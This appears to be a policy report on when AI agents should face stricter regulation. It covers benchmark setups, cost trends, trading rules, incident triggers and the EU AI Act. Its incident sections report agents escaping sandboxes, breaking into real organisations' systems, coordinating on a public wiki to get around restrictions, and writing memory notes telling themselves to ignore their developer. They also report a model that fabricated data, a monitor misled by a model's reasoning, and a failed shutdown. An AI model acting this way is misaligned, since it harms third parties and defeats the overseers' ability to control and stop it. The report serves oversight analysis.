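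When a company's agent moves from dealing with people to dealing with other companies' agents, that should count as a change, even if the company hasn't modified the agent. For example, a retailer's agent might tell a courier's agent that a parcel is lost. The courier's agent records the loss based only on that message, and the retailer's agent then treats the record as independent confirmation and pays a refund. Each company's log shows an agent following its rules.

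### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple computer games, measures unusually clearly how much an agent's setup matters. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In the standard setup used by ARC Prize, which runs the test, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

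Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November and 100% on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The table also includes two other models' results, taken from the same article and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
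| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard setup, at 81.2%. If a law applied stricter rules at 90%, none of these models would reach the threshold on the standard setup, but all three in the table would reach it on the other setup.

A customer can get much of this gain by changing settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to how the standard setup handled memory. The setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output to about a sixth. OpenAI has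 an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

More computing at run time also helped, but mainly when memory was poor. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted setup, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%. A regulator who specifies only the amount of computing for a test could therefore get very different results depending on the setup.

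OpenAI already uses both memory settings in its own products, so the higher score is closer to what its customers get. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to compare developers fairly, which is a sensible aim for a benchmark but the wrong one for a safety threshold. These games have fixed rules and depend heavily on remembering what happened earlier, so the gap won't be the same size for every job, but long unattended jobs also depend on memory.

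### The same ability gets cheaper

An agent can also meet a threshold because a cheap model now does what only an expensive one could do before. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate,

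cost after *t* years = cost today / 13^*t*

A job that costs $4,000 in computing today would cost about $308 in a year and $24 in two, which almost any fraudster could afford.

The cost in one of the report's examples fell much faster. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about $0.30 in January 2025 and $0.0004 under 18 months later. That is a drop of about 80-fold a year, so it would be a mistake to use this example for planning.

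Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline, with posted prices roughly halving each year after adjustment for model quality. The price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens. At Zhu's quality-adjusted pace, the $4,000 job would take more than seven years to fall to $20, compared with about two at Roodman's. Roodman's measure is closer to what a regulator needs to set a threshold, since a criminal can pick the cheapest model that is good enough. But Roodman's figures come from benchmark questions and games, and nobody has shown that the cost of a week-long intrusion falls as quickly.

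Open models are catching up through better scaffolds as well as lower prices. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on a downloadable Qwen model, that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran for no more than nine hours on one graphics card, without internet access. The tasks and setups differed, so the comparison is loose. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many improvements, including compressing the model, training it further, and having the agent save confirmed rules and reusable programs in files.

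Small models don't get such scores without added engineering. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. Once someone has done the engineering, others can copy it, and according to Faisal, all of the competition's winning solutions are open source.

A fixed ability threshold will therefore cover a few large developers at first and many small ones later. Raising the threshold makes sense if experience has shown the ability to be harmless or if defences have improved, but not merely because more people have the ability. The regulator will still be tempted to raise it to keep the workload manageable.

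### Algorithmic trading

Some agents have a lot of autonomy but need few general AI rules, because industry-specific rules already cover what they do. The European Union's 2014 markets directive, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of orders with limited or no human intervention. Because the definition is based on autonomy, it covers even simple programs.

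A 2017 regulation requires an investment firm to test a trading algorithm away from the live market before deployment and again before any substantial update. The firm must then release the algorithm with preset limits, such as on the number and value of orders and the number of markets. Automatic controls must block orders that are too large or priced too far from the market. The firm must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

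Each year the firm also tests its systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. If the trading agent's busiest day in that period had 4,000 orders, the systems would have to handle about 8,000. The firm tells its national authority that it trades algorithmically. The authority can ask for details of the strategies, limits and tests, but it does not approve every algorithm in advance.

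The emphasis on updates is justified, because the faulty program at Knight Capital resulted from one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server, unused for years, then sent millions of orders. Testing the new code alone would not have revealed the problem.

These duties apply to each firm separately, but many firms' agents could all sell at the same moment, and no firm can detect that risk by testing only its own agents. MiFID II addresses the risk by requiring exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

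Financial rules would protect people less well against other kinds of agent. Cancelling a trading agent's orders works because orders wait in a queue before they become trades, but emails don't wait in a queue unless someone builds one. If a firm gave its trading agent a browser and an email account to gather market rumours, the financial rules would still cover its orders, but a general regulator should look at its browsing and emails.

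### Which changes should count

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes that a company write down what its agent may do alone, what it may only propose, and what it may never do, and state in advance how it will retest the agent after a change. Arora and colleagues developed this approach with two experienced practitioners and two worked examples, but have not yet tried it on real systems. Combined with Safin and Balta's levels, Reid and colleagues' settings and the ARC results, it suggests a list like the one below, in which the 50% figure is only illustrative.

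| Change | Calls for a fresh assessment | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and accounts | The agent can do something new outside the company, especially if it is costly to undo | A second search engine |
| Approval | No one approves an action that is costly to undo | Internal drafts no longer need approval |
| Memory and running time | The longest unsupervised run grows by 50%, or notes carry over between jobs | The same job finishes sooner |
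| Scaffold | The score on a fixed set of tasks rises by more than an agreed margin | A repair that leaves the score unchanged |
| Model | Any new model, though a short test may be enough | A move to different servers |
| Other agents | An agent takes over a person's step, or deals with another organisation's agents | More copies working within the same total limits |
| Purpose | The provider advertises a new use, or customers have found one | Odd requests that the agent declines |

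A company should always compare a new version of an agent with the last version that someone assessed. If it compares each version only with the one before, it can extend the agent's longest run by 5% nine times, a total increase of 55%, without triggering a review.

Whoever makes the change should have to report it, whether that is the model's developer or the business that uses the agent, because the other may not know about it.

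### A customer-service agent through three updates

In a hypothetical case, an online furniture shop uses an agent to handle 3,000 conversations a day. The agent reads order records, answers questions about deliveries and proposes refunds for staff to approve. It starts in the lighter tier.

In the first update, the shop installs a newer model. The share of correct answers rises from 90% to 94%, so a test of accuracy alone would approve the update. Arora and colleagues would also retest the limits on what the agent may do, so the shop makes 500 scripted attempts to get another customer's address out of it. The new model reveals an address eight times, compared with once for the old model. The shop goes back to the old model until it has fixed the problem, and the agent stays in the lighter tier.

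In the second update, a manager changes one setting so that refunds of up to $200 no longer need approval. If someone finds a story that always persuades the agent to give a refund and spreads it online, the shop could lose up to $600,000 in a day. After the new assessment, the shop adds two controls borrowed from trading. It caps total refunds at $10,000 a day and holds each payment for an hour so that staff can cancel all pending payments. With these controls, the agent can reasonably stay in the lighter tier.

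The third update gives the agent a browser and an email account so that it can pursue claims with couriers over lost parcels. A claim can run for three weeks, and some couriers use their own agents to reply, so the update meets the tests for tools, running time and other agents. The tools are also more dangerous together. A stranger could hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that followed them might email out customers' addresses or pay false refunds.

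This agent should leave the lighter tier, at least until it passes tests of the whole combination. The shop still calls it a customer-service agent, so a regulator who classified it by that description would have no reason to review its tier. EU law has rules on modifications and changed purposes, but they apply only to some systems.

### The objection that nobody could keep up

Software companies often release updates every week. At the illustrative price of $50,000 per test used earlier, assessing each weekly update would cost the furniture shop $2.6 million a year, probably more than the agent saves. Delays could also make agents less safe, because a company would have to wait for permission to repair a security flaw. There would also be far too many agents to examine individually. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's upper estimate that nearly 2 billion could soon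 exist if they run on cheap models.

A million copies of an agent with the same tools and limits need only one assessment, so the number of agents is a weaker objection than the pace of updates. The most promising reply to the objection about updates is to approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical devices, under a power Congress gave it in 2022. A manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

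A plan for the furniture shop might allow new models that pass the 500 address tests, any change of wording, and refunds within the existing caps. The shop would number each version and keep a way to restore the previous one. It could make urgent security repairs immediately and report them afterwards. If 50 of the year's 52 updates fell within the plan, the shop would need two outside assessments, costing $100,000, plus its own tests. A new kind of irreversible action, or a new purpose, would always fall outside the plan.

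Advance approval works only as well as the tests in the plan, which people write before they know how the next model will fail. Approving changes one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. With ten tools, a company could test all 45 pairs, but there are more than a thousand possible sets. Arora and colleagues propose forbidding certain combinations and requiring a check before any action that changes something outside the system.

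A company can also release each update to a few customers first, as trading firms do when they start an algorithm with low limits. This finds common faults quickly but can miss rare ones for weeks. If the shop gives the new version 1% of its conversations, or 30 a day, a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations will take about a month to appear. A shop that updates every week would usually have released the faulty version to all its customers by then, so the daily cap on refunds has to stay in place after the trial ends.

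## Incidents and monitoring as triggers

Some faults only show up in use. A regulator can learn about them from providers' serious-incident reports, near misses (cases in which an agent broke a limit but did no harm), usage data, complaints, and its own enquiries. Any of these could justify moving an agent to a stricter tier. Several developers disclosed serious incidents in 2026, mostly from tests of models without their usual safeguards.

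### The Hugging Face break-in

In May 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and offline began leaving each other notes in an internal service for distributing software. By 26 May, one agent had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both problems in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Staff repaired the service, and security testing resumed.

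The tests included 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their notes. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept going to satisfy a marking rule that they had read about online and that OpenAI's version of the test didn't use.

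OpenAI found the agents through an alert on 19 July and announced its involvement two days later. The company calls the incident a "warning shot". Transformer, a publication about AI, called it a textbook case of loss of control, though it accepted that the models were only going to extremes to pass a test.

A duty to report near misses could have helped in May, because an agent that was meant to be offline had reached the internet more than six weeks before the break-in. A duty to report serious harm would not have helped, since nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed. OpenAI had another such warning from a model trained for long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access to the model.

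### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped its cyber tests the same day and found all three cases the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

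In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no others of similar severity.

All four happened in exercises built by the same outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

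| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, took user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
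| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security firm's systems | Kept writing that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

On 30 July Anthropic judged these cases to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had changed its mind by September, after researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked like luck, since it carried on in most replays. Anthropic now says the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. It admits it relied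 too much on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

The company still considers the misconduct narrow. The models pursued only the tasks it had given them, and the company found no attempt to hide what they did. METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and to other transcripts.

A regulator that had demanded a full explanation within days would have received the first judgement. It makes more sense to ask for the facts quickly and the cause later, and to let the provider correct its account without penalty.

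The cases also tested Anthropic's monitors. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written claim that nothing was real. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the share rose to about 50%. A regulator who relies on a provider's alerts will therefore not learn of incidents that the provider's monitor misses. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the break-ins.

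Anthropic also turned the incidents into new tests. In a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation tries to provoke misconduct. But a regulator could ask every developer to run such a test once one company reports an incident.

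### Other developers and outside witnesses

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions Meta's disclosure that a model entered a real organisation's systems during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), an OpenAI model also attacked a real website during one of Irregular's exercises. The exercise was misconfigured and connected to the internet, and its fictional target had the same name as the website. Claude Opus 4.7's case also involved an internet connection and a shared name. A regulator who counted incidents separately for each developer could miss that both involved the same contractor, so incident reports should name the contractors involved.

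Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. Isolation would not have prevented this incident, because the institute had given the access deliberately.

Outsiders sometimes notice an incident first. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages that agents posted on a German wiki over six weeks, using 3,700 names they had given themselves. The agents shared test answers and discussed how other agents could get around their restrictions. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, researchers connected the posts to OpenAI partly through internet addresses, and the company acknowledged the case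 as misalignment. The wiki's administrator had been deleting the pages since at least June. A complaint from the administrator would have been useful evidence only if a regulator could have traced the agents to their developer.

### OpenAI's pause in September

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set time limits for responding to suspicious behaviour. As Fortune (2026) reported in August, monitors had to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff couldn't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they had to pause the run.

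On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. It was practising search on a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) says monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, well inside the limit. But the automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Under the August rule, staff should have stopped it about two hours earlier.

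OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it had based its safety argument on the assumptions that models couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any that did. The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI closed the gap and tested the system further.

The company has since changed three parts of the system:

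- **Containment.** Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using its strongest models to attack the new barriers. They found ways out of virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.
- **Stopping.** OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system itself fails, the models stop too. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.
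- **Permission to continue.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company also argues in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. If the August limits still apply to alerts that need human judgement, an agent could run for about an hour before that happens. This is still a great improvement on July, when agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for more than a week before OpenAI noticed. The new monitoring also requires a fifth more computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

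Nobody has reported any damage from the September breach, so a rule that ranked incidents only by harm would put it near the bottom. But the breach showed that a developer couldn't stop its own model when it needed to. A failed shutdown should count as serious even if no harm occurs while the agent is still running.

### How late the evidence comes

| Incident | Earliest known date | Who noticed | Public by |
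|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, then Hugging Face | 26 May | OpenAI's security monitoring, on 19 July | 21 July |
| Claude's first three break-ins | April | Anthropic, searching old records in July | 30 July |
| Claude's fourth break-in | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
| OpenAI agents' posts on the wiki | June | The wiki's administrator, then outside researchers | 4 September |
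| OpenAI's shutdown failure | 20 September | An automatic monitor, within 15 minutes | 26 September |

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the earliest dated from October 2025, eleven months before the disclosure. In one case a model searched for other people's leaked access keys, then made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. In another, a model used summaries as memory and wrote instructions in them to ignore its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.

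OpenAI now promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other organisations, such as Hugging Face, can take longer. The deadlines are voluntary. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the industry had no common standard for disclosure and hoped the company's approach would inform one.

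A developer that keeps good records can avoid much of the delay. Anthropic found its first three cases, which were up to three months old, within a day of looking. But a regulator would be unlikely to find such cases by reading randomly chosen logs. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones. An inspector should instead search all the logs for specific signs, such as an internet connection from a test that was meant to be offline, then read the runs that match.

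### Regulators' enquiries

Regulators can demand information about incidents without waiting for companies to publish it. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

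Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, made enquiries on 8 October. That law could apply to a break-in like the one in which Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk.

Both regulators are using powers written for other purposes. The commission can ask whether a company misled its customers, and the commissioner can ask whether somebody mishandled personal data. Answering these questions doesn't establish whether an agent is too dangerous for its present tier, although the documents might help someone else decide. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the federal government's review of new models as voluntary, with no published details. A subpoena is slower than this review, but a company can't simply decline to answer it.

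### What usage data could add

Usage data could give a warning before anyone is harmed. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that the longest 0.1% of unattended work stretches in Claude Code nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was fairly steady and did not jump when new models came out, so a regulator who reviewed agents only at each release would have missed it.

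The study's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is harder to turn into a trigger, because more interruptions could mean people are paying closer attention or the agent is making more mistakes. The number of hard-to-undo actions that agents take without anyone's approval might be a better measure. If a provider's figure rose from 8,000 to 24,000 a month without a similar rise in use, the regulator would have good reason to ask why.

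Providers can't supply all of this. Anthropic could study whole sessions in Claude Code, but when customers built their own agents on its models, it saw only individual tool calls. Nobody collects such data for models that people download and run on their own computers.

Developers also publish little about safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. The other seven agents, or 23%, had some outside testing, compared with fewer than 10% of the developers in the earlier index. The two indexes covered different agents, so this may not be an improvement.

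### Punishing the honest

Triggers based on reported incidents can reward companies that don't look for incidents. Suppose one developer has agents that cause 100 incidents in a year, and it reports 90. A rival's agents cause 300, but the rival monitors them poorly and reports only 30. A rule that imposes stricter duties after 50 reports would apply to the first developer but not to its more dangerous rival.

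Before any victim had complained, Anthropic searched its records and published what it found. By October it was answering subpoenas about safety incidents. The investigation may have had other causes, but a rival's lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is safer for the company not to search its records.

Aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. An AI regulator could similarly waive fines for incidents that a company finds and reports promptly, and impose larger fines when a victim or an outside researcher finds the incident first.

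However, waiving a provider's fine for honest reporting should not keep its agent in the lighter tier. An agent that keeps breaking into other people's systems is dangerous even if its provider reports it honestly. Some laws already require companies to report serious incidents, but this works only if companies must also look for them.

### A rule based on counts and severity

A regulator could sort incidents into three levels. Level 1 covers near misses, in which an agent breaks a limit but does no harm. Level 2 covers reversible harm, such as a mistaken payment that the bank returns. Level 3 covers unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, serious irreversible harm, and any failure to stop an agent on command.

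A review would start after one Level 3 incident, 30 Level 2 incidents in a month, or a Level 2 rate clearly above one in 10,000 tasks. Level 1 incidents would go into a monthly report, and repeated ones with the same cause would count as Level 2. Under this rule, each of Claude's break-ins would have started a review, as would OpenAI's failed shutdown. These incidents involved models running without their usual safeguards, so the review should cover the developer's testing as well as any product built on the model.

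The rule needs both a count and a rate, as two hypothetical agents show. The first runs errands for the public and completes 10 million tasks a month. The second handles claims for a few small insurers and completes 2,000 a month.

| | Errand agent | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 10,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Level 2 incidents | 40 | 2 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 4 | 1,000 |
| Count of 30 or more | Review | No review |
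| Rate clearly above 1 in 10,000 | No review | Review |

The errand agent harms 20 times as many people as the claims agent, but each of the claims agent's tasks is 250 times as likely to go wrong. Both deserve a review, though the results would probably differ. The errand agent's provider might find that one faulty tool caused most of the 40 incidents and repair it. The insurers might have to approve every payment until their agent improves.

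Two incidents in 2,000 tasks are enough to justify a review. If the claims agent's true rate were exactly the permitted one in 10,000, it would have a 1.8% chance of causing two or more. A single incident would not be convincing, because the chance of at least one would be 18%. Even two can be bad luck. Among 1,000 such agents at exactly the permitted rate, about 18 would reach two incidents in any given month, so the rule should lead to a review before it leads to stricter duties.

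A provider could lower its incident rate per task by splitting each job into ten smaller tasks. Counting incidents per thousand outside actions, such as emails and payments, would make this harder, though agents can also take unnecessary actions, which would also lower the rate.

A clean record also means much less for the claims agent. A month without incidents would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one in 670 tasks. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without an incident, or 15 months of work. The insurers will probably have replaced the model by then, so for rarely used agents the regulator has to rely mainly on tests.

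## How the EU AI Act can impose stricter duties

The European Union's AI Act can put an agent under stricter rules in two ways. One set of duties covers the general-purpose model inside the agent and falls on the model's developer, while the other covers the finished system and falls mainly on whoever sells it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the text as amended in July 2026. Although the amended text includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that testing bodies use when they apply for official approval, being an agent does not by itself trigger either set of duties.

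### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

Article 51 creates a stricter tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model falls into this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A fault in such a model could spread through the many products built on it. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The 2026 amendments did not change this threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

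A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, or the model stays in the tier.

Meta could try the argument for its ageing Llama 3.1 405B. It has time to do so, because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

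Comparing each model with the best ones available can also miss capable models. As abilities become easier to build, a small model in 2028 may do what only frontier models could do in 2026, yet it would not match "the most advanced" models of 2028. A regulator who wanted to apply the stricter duties to it would have to rely on its impact instead.

### Designating a smaller model

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, reach in the EU market and the number of registered end-users. The item on test results includes the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to. The Commission's *How are AI agents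 addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

The start-up's $20 web agent from the earlier comparison runs on a free, downloadable model that falls just below the threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply. The model might still be designated if agents built on it started carrying out long intrusions.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, could start the process by sending a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must include a contact at the provider, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons for sending it. The Commission can also start the process without an alert.

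Next, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can open an informal dialogue with the developer. The Commission can then formally request documents. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.

Testing comes next, but the Act does not clearly allow it before a model is designated. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate the risks of a model *with systemic risk*. A model awaiting designation is not in that tier yet. Article 90 more broadly allows the Commission to use its powers to assess an alert, so it could probably test the model before designating it, but a developer might contest this. The problem hardly matters for a downloadable model, because the Commission can download it like anyone else or pay the start-up $20 for a month's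 subscription.

The Commission then decides whether to designate the model, and Articles 52 and 90 set no deadline for that decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment from six months after designation, giving objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the developer could first ask on 1 September. If the Commission refused on 1 December, the developer could ask again six months later, from 1 June 2028.

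There is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model because of its autonomy or tools, and its guidance on agents gives no example. The Commission seems to have put other work first. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note from February that ranked enforcement procedures first, also prioritised a review of the compute threshold, and gave the systemic-risk criteria lower priority. This order is odd if compute is becoming a worse guide to ability, though a revised threshold would be quick to apply.

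### What a designation changes

Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and attack. A free, open model loses its exemption from the documentation rules.

None of these duties falls on the start-up, which chose the browser, the prepaid card and the four-day run. Annex XIII refers to a model's tools, but the downloadable model has none until somebody connects them, so the Commission would have to judge it partly by what other companies have built.

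A designation may also come too late. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it can't recall copies that are already on other people's computers. A designation would do the most good before release, when the Commission is least likely to have heard of a smaller model.

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include evaluating models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small developer with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €15 million. For breaking the rules on high-risk systems, small companies face the lower of the two limits, which would be €60,000 for this developer.

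Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this year's laboratory incidents as the first test of the new enforcement powers. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act covers the Hugging Face break-in. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the models involved. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from the development of systemic-risk models.

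The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes: death or serious injury to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI's failed shutdown in September caused no reported harm, so it would probably not qualify.

### The Code of Practice

Developers of systemic-risk models can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. The Code is much more specific about agents than the Act. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, every developer that follows the Code has to examine four risks, whatever other risks it finds: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

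The Code also addresses the weak elicitation that makes many tests unreliable. Developers have to test a model with tools and scaffolding, in open-ended tasks that could reveal unexpected abilities. They also have to consider whether the model keeps learning in use and whether it might collude with other AI systems. Outside evaluators take part, and developers add incident reports and user feedback to the test results.

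The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers linked to the model's abilities and a safety margin for errors and future improvements. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards can include limits on access, release in stages, and controls on the agent itself.

The Code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Each role needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. With clearer roles, OpenAI's leaders might have learned of the early warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in.

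The Code is vaguest about the problems that were worst in those incidents. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out that it acknowledges risks from interactions between agents but doesn't explain how to reduce them or whether the model's developer is responsible for them. They also want the AI Office to explain what counts as adequate protection against loss of control. Until it does, even a developer who follows the Code conscientiously may have to guess whether its protections are adequate.

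### High-risk systems and their intended purpose

The second route leads to the high-risk tier for AI systems, which a system can enter under Article 6 in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Alternatively, its provider can intend it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice.

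Intended purpose means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. Regulating a system by its intended purpose is an approach taken from product safety law. It works well for a system that ranks job applicants, because the provider knows what customers will do with it, but poorly for a general-purpose agent, because each customer decides what the agent does.

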